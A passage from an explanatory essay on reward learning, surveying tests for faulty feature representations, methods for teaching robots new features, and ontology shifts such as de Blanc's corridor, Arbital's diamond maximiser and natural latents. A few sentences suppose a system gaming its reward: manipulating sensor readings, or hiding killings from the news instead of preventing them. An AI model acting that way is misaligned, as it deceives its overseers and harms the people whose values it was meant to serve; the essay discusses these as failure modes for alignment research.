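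This comparison can reveal missing features, merged distinctions and noisy readings without anyone having to name them. A developer can then read the pairs where the two models disagree most and look for a pattern. Movva and colleagues made such a comparison between their 32 discovered features and a fine-tuned reward model.

The flexible model needs enough data, and its input must contain the missing information. A gap may also come from something people don't endorse, such as a tendency to pick the longer answer. A small gap doesn't show that the features mean what their names suggest, because SparseRM did nearly as well with random directions as with chosen ones.

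The comparison can also lead a developer to the wrong repair for a mismatched concept. A flexible model could learn that Alice skips the bakery whenever she would have to walk through a building to reach it, and so predict her trips better than a reward based only on her destinations. The developer might then add a feature for walking through buildings and give it a negative weight, although Alice doesn't mind walking through buildings and skips the bakery because she thinks the building is locked.

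### Judging without the list

Evaluators can also compare complete results without seeing the criteria. They only need to notice that one result seems worse, so this test can detect faults that nobody thought to list. It works best on a system that has already been trained on the reward, because training may have made the omitted quality bad enough to notice. A fault that was too rare to affect the original comparisons could by then appear in every answer.

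The evaluators still have to be able to notice the error. A patient may prefer a confident answer without knowing it is wrong, and a language model that judges other models may miss the same things they do. Disagreement between models can help locate unclear principles, but it cannot reveal a concern that every model omits in the same way.

Evaluators also find it harder to say what is wrong than to choose the better result. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) say that people miss objectives because they consider too narrow a range and don't think deeply enough within it. People listed more objectives when they were given categories, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Bond and colleagues found no loss of quality. A developer could therefore tell reviewers that the list probably lacks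 something important, instead of asking whether it looks complete.

### Separating things that usually go together

Changing which features occur together tests whether the system has been using one in place of another. For the coffee robot, this could mean moving the person to the other side of the desk. For a chatbot, it could mean comparing short accurate answers with long inaccurate ones.

Take the true value 2a + 3b again, with a learned reward that contains only a. Suppose the person makes no slips, and the differences in a and b are normal with equal variance. The learned reward then predicts this share of her choices:

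| Correlation between a and b in the test | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 0.5, as in training | 80% |
| 0 | 69% |
| −0.5 | 56% |
| −0.8 | 43% |

A developer who tested only on held-out data might be satisfied with the score of 80%. A reward with the right weights on both features would predict every choice correctly in all four tests, so the fall shows that something is wrong. The same test can show that an accuracy score also rises with how confident an answer sounds, if some of the accurate answers sound hesitant.

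Such a test is easiest to design when the developer already suspects a particular feature. Otherwise, she can randomly vary as much of the scene as possible, which may separate the missing feature from its stand-in without anyone having to identify it. But once the two are uncorrelated, the missing feature behaves like the independent u in the probit example, so its effect would look like noise in new training data collected this way. Repeated questions or a flexible model could then help distinguish that effect from noise.

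The developer can also vary what the person knows. If Alice starts going to the bakery after someone tells her the building is unlocked, her earlier trips reflected her beliefs about the building rather than a preference for the restaurant.

The tests have different strengths:

| Test | Missing feature or merged distinction | Mismeasured feature | Mismatched concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low β for every set of weights | Yes, unless another feature stands in for it | If the errors are large | Only if no reward fits the behaviour |
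| Repeated questions | Yes, unless another feature stands in for it | Yes, for noisy readings | Rarely, because a false belief gives consistent answers |
| Flexible model | If the input contains it and the data separate it from other features | If the full input is more accurate | May show a gap but suggest the wrong repair |
| Judging without the list | If evaluators notice the harm | If evaluators notice the harm | If evaluators know what the person did not |
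| Changed correlations | If the test separates it from its stand-in | Yes, for readings that mix two things | If the test changes what the person knows |

Asking people the same questions more than once is probably the best first test, since it needs no new features and no second model. If their answers are consistent but the learned reward cannot predict them, the developer has good reason to stop attributing the errors to the annotators. If the reward predicts the answers well, she still needs to test it on data where the features are correlated differently, because a feature that stands in for another can pass every test on ordinary data.

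## Learning or extending the representation from people

When a test shows that the representation is faulty, the developer has to decide how much of it to rebuild. She can keep the feature list and teach its neglected entries again, redefine some entries, have people teach a new feature, or drop the list and learn the reward from raw inputs. Methods that can change more of the representation can correct more kinds of error, but they usually need more data from people.

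### Asking again about features the robot already has

Sometimes the robot has the right feature, but the person demonstrates it badly. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on the cup's distance from a laptop and pay little attention to its distance from another person. Merker and colleagues sort features into three groups: well taught, underspecified (relevant, but neglected in the demonstrations) and irrelevant. They use the variance in the demonstrations to find underspecified features, and a language model to identify irrelevant ones from a description of the task.

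The robot then edits what it learned from the demonstrations. Suppose it came away with these estimates, where a positive weight means that farther is better:

| Distance to | Weight learned from demonstrations | Weight after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Person | 0.0 ± 0.1 | Any value equally likely |
| Apple | 0.3 ± 0.1 | Close to 0 |

If the true weight for the person is 0.6, the first estimate is wrong by six standard deviations, and a robot that started from it would use its early questions to correct its overconfidence. The edited version, which Merker and colleagues call an *informed prior*, avoids this. The robot then asks the question that should be most informative about the weights. This will usually be a choice between two routes that differ in their distance to the person, since the robot is most uncertain about that weight.

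The robot can also explain which feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it. It then interprets her answer with a modified Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ βᵢ wᵢ (φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)))

where βᵢ is positive for the features named in the explanation and zero for all the others.

In simulations covering 20 combinations of neglected features, the informed prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the features neglected in the demonstrations were the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them.

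Twelve people answered ten questions on each of two coffee tasks under four conditions: with the informed prior, with explanations, with both, and with neither. The prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

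That participant had noticed a real problem, which also appeared in simulations. With one neglected feature, the rewards learned with explanations improved quickly and then got worse. From answers that consider only the distance to the person, the robot can learn that farther is better, but not how much distance from the laptop she would give up for it. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation to cover more features as the robot learns, but they have not yet tested this.

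The user study also gave the robot the correct grouping of features, but in practice the grouping may be wrong. A robot that labels a well-taught feature as underspecified discards good information until new answers replace it. Labelling a relevant feature as irrelevant is probably worse, because a robot that uses explanations will treat every later answer as uninformative about that feature.

The method also assumes a list of candidate features, so it improves weak teaching but cannot add a feature missing from the list. For example, if the robot has no measure of its distance to people, it cannot design a question about that distance or ask anyone to pay attention to it.

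### Asking which features drove a choice

A developer can also ask people what they liked about the option they chose, because the choice alone doesn't show this. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this with a mushroom-picking game. The mushrooms differ in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. People say which of two mushrooms is better, which one is better on each feature, and which features mattered to their choice. The learner gives equal weight to two Bradley–Terry losses, one for whole mushrooms and one for single features.

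It also assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention had no influence on her choice. It can therefore swap those features between the two mushrooms and keep her answer. If she mentions two of the six features, there are 15 ways to swap one or more of the other four, so one answer can yield up to 15 extra comparisons.

The combined method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did, especially when only one or three of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results, and those who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms. However, the researchers gave participants the scoring rules, so the study shows that people can communicate preferences they have just been taught, which is easier than working out their own. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based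 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains a reward model on people's reasons as well as their preferences.

Assuming that people don't care about what they don't mention is risky. Suppose a woman prefers a route that stays 0.8 metres from both the laptop and the nearest person to one that stays 0.2 metres from both, but she mentions only the laptop. Swapping the two routes' distances to the person creates a comparison she never made, in which she supposedly accepts a cup passing 0.2 metres from someone to protect the laptop. She may have forgotten to mention the person, just as most of the business students in the last section failed to list at least one of their five most important objectives.

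Reasons can also reveal that a feature is missing, but only if somebody reads them. In a second test, about booking flights, GPT-4 converted people's descriptions into yes-or-no marks for eight features, including price and number of stops. Those marks could not have recorded a remark about legroom. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the learner can match what people say to features it already has.

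### Redefining features

A robot may have a feature for the distance to the stove and still treat a hot stove and a cold one alike. This is a merged distinction, because people care about the distance only when the stove is hot. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) replaces each affected feature with a *calibrated* one, which a small neural network computes from the original feature and the rest of the robot's state. When the stove is cold, the calibrated feature should have the same value at every distance.

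To teach the robot a calibrated feature, a person compares two situations and says in which one the robot better respects that feature, or that there is no difference. For example, two positions near a cold stove should count as equal. Once the robot has learned the calibrated features, it learns their weights from ordinary comparisons.

Twelve people used these questions to teach a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on how sharp it is, and how far to stay from a stove, depending on how hot it is. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the originals, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. For the distance from a person, six participants wanted much the same thing and the other six described five variations, so a designer who wrote one rule for everybody would have misjudged several of them.

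Language can change the list more quickly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses GPT-4o to interpret spoken or written corrections. Suppose a user tells the robot not to spill coffee on her laptop. FLEX makes up to three changes, in this order:

1. It checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
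2. It infers a broader purpose, such as protecting electronics, and extends the feature to phones and calculators.
3. It decides whether each feature on the list is still relevant, and might remove one about a bowl.

Demonstrations then set the weights. The reasoning is that words are good for identifying what matters, but demonstrations better show how much each thing matters.

An earlier method, ALGAE, can only add features. On a scale from 0 (worst path) to 1 (best path), it scored 1.00 when the robot lacked a feature and 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. This supports having more than one kind of edit. But the second and third edits rely on GPT-4o's guesses about what the user would want. She has said nothing about bowls, and her complaint about a laptop is poor evidence that she doesn't care about bowls. If she does care, the robot cannot recover the deleted feature from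 the demonstrations.

### Teaching a new feature by moving the robot

Some features are easier to show than to describe. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let people teach them by guiding the robot's arm. The method, FERL, works like this:

1. A person pushes the arm to correct its path. The robot estimates its situational confidence, which measures how well its features explain the push. If the confidence is high enough, the robot updates its weights as usual.
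2. If the confidence is low, the robot asks for *feature traces*. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person puts the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.
3. The robot trains a small neural network to compute the new feature from raw positions.
4. It adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. The push moved the cup away from the laptop, so the robot gives closeness to the laptop a negative weight and plans a new path.

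The third step relies on the order of the states in a trace, since every earlier state should have more of the feature than every later one. For two states s and s′, the network uses

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′))

which is the Bradley–Terry model applied to a single feature instead of the whole reward. Training also treats the starting points of all the traces as equal, and likewise the end points, so that different traces share a scale.

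This produces many comparisons from a few movements. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, contains 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410, and matching their starts with each other and their ends with each other adds another 90, for a total of 7,500. These provide much less information than 7,500 independent judgements, because neighbouring states are nearly the same, but the person only has to move the arm ten times.

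Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning (deep IRL), which trains a neural network to find a reward that explains complete demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one relevant feature. An expert gave FERL up to ten traces and some corrective pushes, and gave deep IRL up to ten demonstrations, which were longer, averaging 61 states. The researchers also gave deep IRL's network the features the robot already had. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, while deep IRL did not improve consistently with more demonstrations.

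A trace isolates one feature, whereas a demonstration combines everything the person cares about. A trace also deliberately includes bad states that demonstrations rarely visit, such as the robot's arm hanging over the laptop, so the robot learns what to avoid as well as what to do.

Non-experts could teach features too. Twelve people with technical backgrounds each gave ten traces for three features, using a mouse to drag a simulated arm. Their features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's. Rewards built on them were still more accurate than those from deep inverse reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations, although an expert had supplied the pushes that set FERL's weights. The researchers had also told participants which features to teach. In ordinary use, a person would have to realise without being told that the robot lacks a feature,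 such as one for laptops.

FERL can add features to the list, but someone still chooses the raw inputs. The researchers found it surprisingly hard to train the network on both positions and orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. They therefore gave it only positions for some features and only orientations for others, which required knowing in advance what kind of feature the person would teach.

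### Starting with an empty list

In a longer study published the following year, Bobu and colleagues built whole rewards this way. The robot starts with no features. The person teaches it features one at a time, with up to ten traces each, and then gives one to three demonstrations to set the weights.

When an expert taught the features, FERL's rewards were generally more accurate than those from deep inverse reinforcement learning, which received 10 to 30 demonstrations. Deep inverse reinforcement learning matched FERL when the reward depended on a single simple feature, but not when it depended on two or three. When the twelve participants taught the features in the simulator, FERL had no reliable advantage.

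Noisy teaching mattered less when only one feature was missing. In the longer study, every feature was mismeasured to some degree, and the method had to learn weights for all of them from demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured the other method, since its demonstrations came from an expert using a real robot. That is a fair objection, but novices are the most likely to have to teach a household robot. Learning features separately helps only if people can teach them fairly accurately.

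### Separate or joint learning?

The alternative is to learn the features and the reward together. Mehta and Losey's robot does this without needing a list of features. For each demonstration or correction, it generates slightly distorted copies of the person's movement and trains a neural network to score the original above the copies. The network can also take known features as extra inputs.

They compared this method with FERL on a real arm, with a simulated person giving 20 demonstrations and corrections. FERL received ten extra traces for each missing feature. The robot's task was to reach a goal in a particular way, and these were the results after all 20 inputs:

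| What the person wanted | All features known | One feature missing | No features known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the table | No clear difference | Joint learning better | Joint learning better |
| Avoid the laptop | FERL better | Joint learning better | Joint learning better |
| Keep the cup upright | FERL better | Joint learning better | Joint learning better |

The first column shows the value of a correct feature list. The joint learner received the same features, but it also had to learn to ignore the rest of its input. The other columns conflict with Bobu and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that Mehta and Losey's joint learner received explicit comparisons with worse movements, while Bobu and colleagues' had to infer what was bad from good demonstrations. Each group also did its own runs of the competing method, so neither study shows which approach is better in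 general.

In another experiment, Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people with different preferences over three features. A standard learner with a fixed list of all three did better than the joint learner. When they removed one feature from the list, collecting more preferences, the usual response to a poor reward, made the standard learner's behaviour worse, because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two.

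In a 2025 study, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared their calibrated features with a joint learner that trained one shared representation on several sets of preferences. Both methods used the same number of questions to learn the representation. When context affected only one feature, calibrated features improved accuracy by up to 15% over the joint learner with five to ten further preference questions. The method could match the joint learner's accuracy with a tenth as many of these questions. The gap narrowed when context affected all three features.

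The set-up somewhat favoured the calibrated features. In the first experiment, the researchers specified for the method which feature the context affected. In both experiments, the simulated people's true rewards were weighted sums of context-adjusted features, which is the form the method assumes. The joint learner would have an advantage with people whose preferences don't fit that form.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also tried freezing the joint learner's representation before the final stage. Freezing made little difference with five to ten questions, but with more questions, the learner did better when its representation could keep changing. This is consistent with the idea that a fixed representation helps mainly when answers are scarce, and limits the learner once there are enough answers to correct the representation.

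Any one user nearly always provides few answers, so *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) learns a shared representation from unlabelled recordings of many users, freezes it, and fits a separate reward for each group of similar users. This keeps noisy labels out of the first stage, but it also removes the only direct evidence there of what people care about. The paper notes that the recordings do not specify which features the representation should preserve.

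Separate features are also easier to inspect. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues plotted their calibrated features and found that some still varied with distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty, even though they should have been constant. The same mistake inside a shared representation would be much harder to find, because no part of the network is meant to represent distance to the stove.

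Either approach can learn a spurious feature, as FERL's trouble with positions and orientations shows. But a developer can test a separately taught feature before it affects the reward, by checking whether its value changes when only the laptop moves.

When a person knows which feature is missing and can show or describe it, teaching it separately is probably better. Joint learning makes more sense when nobody can say what is missing but there are plenty of judgements to learn from. A developer can also combine the two by having people separately teach any feature that a joint learner seems to have learned.

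### What every method still needs

All of these methods depend on some signal that the representation is inadequate. FERL asks for traces only if the robot's current features explain the person's push poorly, so it may never ask when another feature stands in for the missing one, as the laptop did for the person in the coffee experiment. A joint learner can work without detecting the problem first, but it needs judgements of cases where the two features vary separately.

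The raw inputs must also contain the missing information. FLEX can write code for a feature nobody anticipated, but only from the properties in its description of the scene. If the description leaves out the coffee's temperature, the developer has to add a thermometer before FLEX can use a complaint about scalding drinks. Similarly, rewriting a rubric to require true claims does little good if the verifier cannot check whether they are true.

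Finally, people have to be able to express what the representation is missing. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature too abstract for most people to teach by moving a robot's arm. Strict limits are also hard to teach this way, because the movement is supposed to show a gradual change. When one kind of feedback fails, another may work. In Mehta and Losey's example, a teacher who can't reach across a table will give demonstrations that all stop short of the far side, though she could easily compare two complete paths and pick the better one.

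Even when a person only has to compare two options, she needs to notice how they differ. If one route passes over a hidden cable, the developer has to tell her about it before asking which route she prefers.

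## When the system's ontology changes after the values are learned

The methods in the last section change the representation while people are still teaching the system. A capable system may also change it later, by learning a better model of the world. Its values then refer to terms the new model may not contain, even if those terms were adequate when people taught it the values.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer work out what its goal requires. Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid this, because the sensors stay the same when the model changes. But designers care about the world, and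 an agent rewarded for its readings may find ways to manipulate them.

### Diamonds made of atoms

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website set up by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A system's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, measured as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal is far simpler than anything people usually care about, and its definition looks exact.

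Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about protons or neutrons. In the system's model, a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The *utility function*, which does the same job here as a reward function, counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the system discovers nuclear physics. Its best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6, so the count is zero whatever the system does.

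The system might keep acting. Suppose it assigns 99.9% probability to the nuclear model and 0.1% to an alternative in which the world is made of simple atoms and a giant computer is faking the results of physics experiments. One plan would make a tonne of diamond if the nuclear model is right, and another would make a gram if the alternative is right. Each would make nothing otherwise. The system scores the first plan at zero and the second at a thousandth of a gram, so it picks the second. As Arbital points out, a utility function that is constant over all nuclear universes leads to the same behaviour as a belief that such universes are impossible.

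Most people would redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. Arbital calls the search for a general rule for such redefinitions the *utility rebinding problem*. Even this simple redefinition involves a choice about values. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The question of whether carbon-14 counts never came up under the old definition. People face a similar choice about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that make people value one another.

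Comments on the Arbital article object that the problem comes from writing the definition by hand. A system that learned what diamonds are from examples could apply the same learning procedure again under its new physics. This objection is good and fits current methods, which mostly learn goals from data. But the examples may not settle the choices that the new physics raises. Natural diamonds are so old that they contain almost no carbon-14, so a collection of them would not show whether people want carbon-14 included in the definition.

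A system's ontology can also change without new physics. According to Arbital, a system will probably find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it discovers what they are made of. The SARM reward model has a small version of this problem, because its features can change meaning as the layers beneath them continue to train.

### Translating a utility function

De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function U₀ into the new model. For a state s of the new model, the translated utility is

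U₁(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U₀(s′), summing over every state s′ of the old model

Here φ(s′ | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state s′. The method chooses φ together with a second map, from old states to new ones, so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. To predict an action's result in the new model, it can convert the current state to the old model, apply the action there and convert the result back. The search minimises the difference between such predictions and the model's own, for every action and in both directions. It also tries to match the models' predictions about sensor readings.

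In the paper's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second cell to the old second cell and the fourth to the old third. It split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells.

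Suppose the agent is in cell 5 and moves left. The new model puts it in cell 4. The indirect route first converts cell 5 to the old cell 4, and moving left from there leads to the old cell 3. Converting back gives a 72% probability of cell 4 and a 28% probability of cell 3. The two routes don't match exactly because five cells can't map one-to-one onto four.

The same map translates any goal the agent might have had:

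| Goal in the old model | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first row, which was the agent's goal in the paper, is what most people would expect. The second is less convincing, because the 0.5 comes from the geometry of the corridor rather than anyone's preferences. If someone wanted the agent in the second cell because there is a light switch there, having it in the middle cell would be worth nothing to them.

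De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the search is impractical for large models. The method also deliberately ignores how the states are labelled, which can be dangerous. The robot vacuum cleaner in the earlier example moves around a ring of four rooms, with a sensor that detects only carpet or tile. Turning the ring halfway round swaps the room where the baby sleeps with the carpeted room opposite, without changing the effect of any action or any sensor reading. A map that makes this swap gets a perfect score, and a robot that used it would settle in the baby's room.

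### Values that refer to a person's own model

De Blanc's method starts with a utility function over states that programmers understand, but nobody has such a function for human values. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values depend on *latent variables*, which are things they infer instead of observing directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. People care about the truth of these things, not only their own estimates. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out.

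These variables belong to the person's model of the world, and the machine's model may have nothing that corresponds to them. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. If the machine adopts her model, it will make bad predictions, but if it keeps a better model, part of her utility function has no input. The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the world, if anything, the variables in her model refer to. This problem is more fundamental than the mismatch in the bakery example, where the learner and Alice disagreed about whether a building was locked but meant the same thing by "locked".

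Asking people to rank outcomes does not avoid the problem. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures from several possible futures, and she ranks those with news pictures of mass graves low. The system may learn to keep killings out of the news rather than prevent them. If the system instead describes its actions, she may be unable to judge them, just as a medieval farmer could not have judged a plan for genetic engineering. The system also can't learn from her behaviour how much she values the happiness of people she can't affect.

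A person who loses a belief may keep the values attached to it. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but may go on helping the poor for other reasons. Which of her old goals she keeps depends on what else she values, so a machine could not predict this just by comparing her old model of the world with her new one.

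### Concepts that come apart

A concept can also fail when everything it refers to still exists. Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases where a system moves from one imperfect model to another, and a concept that was clear in the first has several reasonable meanings in the second. *Reward splintering for AI design* uses happiness as an example. At present, contentment tends to go together with genuine smiles, certain brain chemicals and saying "I am happy" in surveys, so "happiness" works as a label for all of them. A new drug could produce some of these without the others.

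Medicine provides a real case. Heartbeat and brain function used to stop within minutes of each other, so doctors rarely had to say which of them made a patient alive. With mechanical ventilators, a patient's heart can keep beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. Let h be 1 if the heart is beating and f be 1 if the brain is working. In the old records h and f are almost always equal, so any score of the form

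αh + (1 − α)f

fits them equally well. For a patient on a ventilator with h = 1 and f = 0, the score is α, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

A system could detect splintering by comparing such extensions of its old reward. If they agree, the new feature has done no harm, but if they disagree, the system can act cautiously or ask for guidance. Somebody has to limit which extensions count as reasonable, though nobody has an exact definition of "reasonable", because one can always invent another extension that makes an arbitrary exception.

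A reward can also fail without any change in the model, as when the person in the coffee example moves to the other side of the desk. Monitoring for unusual inputs might catch that failure, but to catch splintering after an update, a developer has to compare the old representation with the new one.

### Natural latents

These problems would be less serious if capable systems tended to arrive at the same concepts, because people could then attach values to concepts that survive changes in the rest of the model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that some concepts will survive, under certain conditions. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that an agent uses to explain how they are related. Λ is a *natural latent* if it has these properties:

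- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

When a gas has settled in a container, its temperature can be measured in either of two well-separated regions. Once the temperature is known, the exact positions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

Suppose another agent makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explains them with a different variable, Λ′, which also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ must be a function of Λ′. X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, so Λ is information they share, and all the information they share has to pass through Λ′. A utility function that depends only on Λ can therefore carry over to the other agent's model, whatever else that model contains.

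They also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. The other agent could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. Λ is then a function of the other agent's variable only if X₁ alone determines Λ. By the same argument, X₂ alone must also determine Λ.

The theorem tolerates small errors. If Λ′ satisfies mediation exactly, the uncertainty about Λ that remains once Λ′ is known is at most twice the uncertainty that remains after seeing X₁ or X₂ alone, whichever is greater. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have agreed to an operation or not, and each witness independently reports this correctly 90% of the time. X₁ and X₂ are the reports of two groups of witnesses. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip:

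| Witnesses in each group | Uncertainty after hearing one group | Most uncertainty the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits |

The guarantee is almost useless with one witness in each group, but with five, the other agent's model must nearly determine whether the patient agreed. The guarantee is therefore useful only for concepts that leave plenty of evidence in separate parts of the world. Trees and temperatures do, but a stranger's private unhappiness may leave very little, even though people care about it a great deal.

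Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. The two agents must also make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but a system often changes its model because the old one made a wrong prediction. This requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, because the agents can disagree about everything else, and the old physics may still be right about the diamonds in a jeweller's window. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, not how to find it. *A Test Suite for Concepts* objects that the research on natural latents has too few worked examples and connects them too loosely to the mathematics.

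### Do trained networks converge?

Whether real systems learn the same concepts is an empirical question. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

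Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), wider networks get higher scores by chance on several common measures of similarity. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues matched images with the wrong captions and measured how similar the networks still appeared. If τ is the score that only 5% of these shuffled comparisons exceed, a raw score s becomes

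(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, and calculated how strongly similarity rose with the language model's capability:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
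| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest to each other | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

More capable models agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes part of this, finding that agreement about relations extends across the whole dataset even after correction, though it weakens considerably under stricter measures of distance. Both papers give reason to doubt that exact distances match. This may not matter for ordinary cases, since a new diamond will probably be close to known diamonds in either network. It matters more at the edges of a concept, where a system has to decide how different something can be and still count as an example.

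*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compares language models on 800 reasoning problems. It divides each model's layers at the point where a probe can first predict whether the answer will be correct. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The paper uses CKA without Gröger and colleagues' correction, and untrained networks scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so the 0.875 is weak evidence of shared concepts. The drop to 0.274 is more informative, because a network's width usually stays the same from layer to layer. It is also discouraging for value learning, because reward models usually compute rewards from the final layer.

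Shared training data could explain some of the similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that related concepts clustered together in three of four models, but true synonyms did so in only one. This is more consistent with models learning which words appear together than with models learning a common set of meanings. If so, a system that later learns from its own experiments may move away from the concepts it shared with others. There is little evidence about this. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions, which are the models an agent would use to plan.

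*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that similarity measures cannot determine what a representation is about. Two networks could match perfectly because each has a feature for "diamond or convincing fake".

### Can labelled cases settle unfamiliar ones?

If a system does have an internal variable close to some human concept, a developer might hope to find it automatically from a finite set of cases that people have labelled, and then rely on it in cases that people cannot judge. Alignment researchers call this *automated ontology identification* and disagree about whether it could be safe.

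The sceptics argue that a safe method must never answer yes when the truth is no, and a useful one must answer yes in at least one case beyond the labelled set. The developer can add that case to the labels and run the method again. If this always works, the process could continue until it covers every case, including those where people would have to decide how to extend the concept. Such decisions depend on what people value, but the original labels recorded only plain facts, so it is hard to see where the method could have got the information. Stopping the process early does not help, because choosing when to stop requires knowing which cases people's concepts don't already cover, and that depends on their values too.

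One reply is that the argument should not assume that the method always works. Each round could extend the concept only half as far as the round before, and the process would then never get past a certain point. Another reply is that the method can classify some cases as unclear, so a system choosing between plans could pick one with a clear result.

The ventilator example gives some support to both sides. Records from before ventilators fit both a definition of death based on the heart and one based on the brain. A cautious method could declare a patient dead only when both definitions agree. That would be safe enough for deciding whether to hold a funeral, and it requires no view about which definition is right. But it wouldn't help a surgeon who needs to know whether a patient on a ventilator can donate organs. To answer that, people had to decide what matters about being alive. The cautious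 method also works only if its list of definitions includes the right one, so a missing feature can still make it fail.

Labelled facts can therefore extend a concept to cases where the reasonable definitions agree, but they probably cannot determine which definition to use where the definitions disagree. The same circularity arises when choosing distinctions before learning values. Text about people's values in a language model's training data can help here too, but it may not settle a question that nobody has yet considered.

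A developer can keep the original labelled cases, run them through the new representation after each major change, and ask people about situations where the plausible definitions now disagree. Arbital points out that the system must still be able to recognise the people it is supposed to ask. If it identifies its programmers as objects made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it will first have to work out what in the new model corresponds to the programmers.
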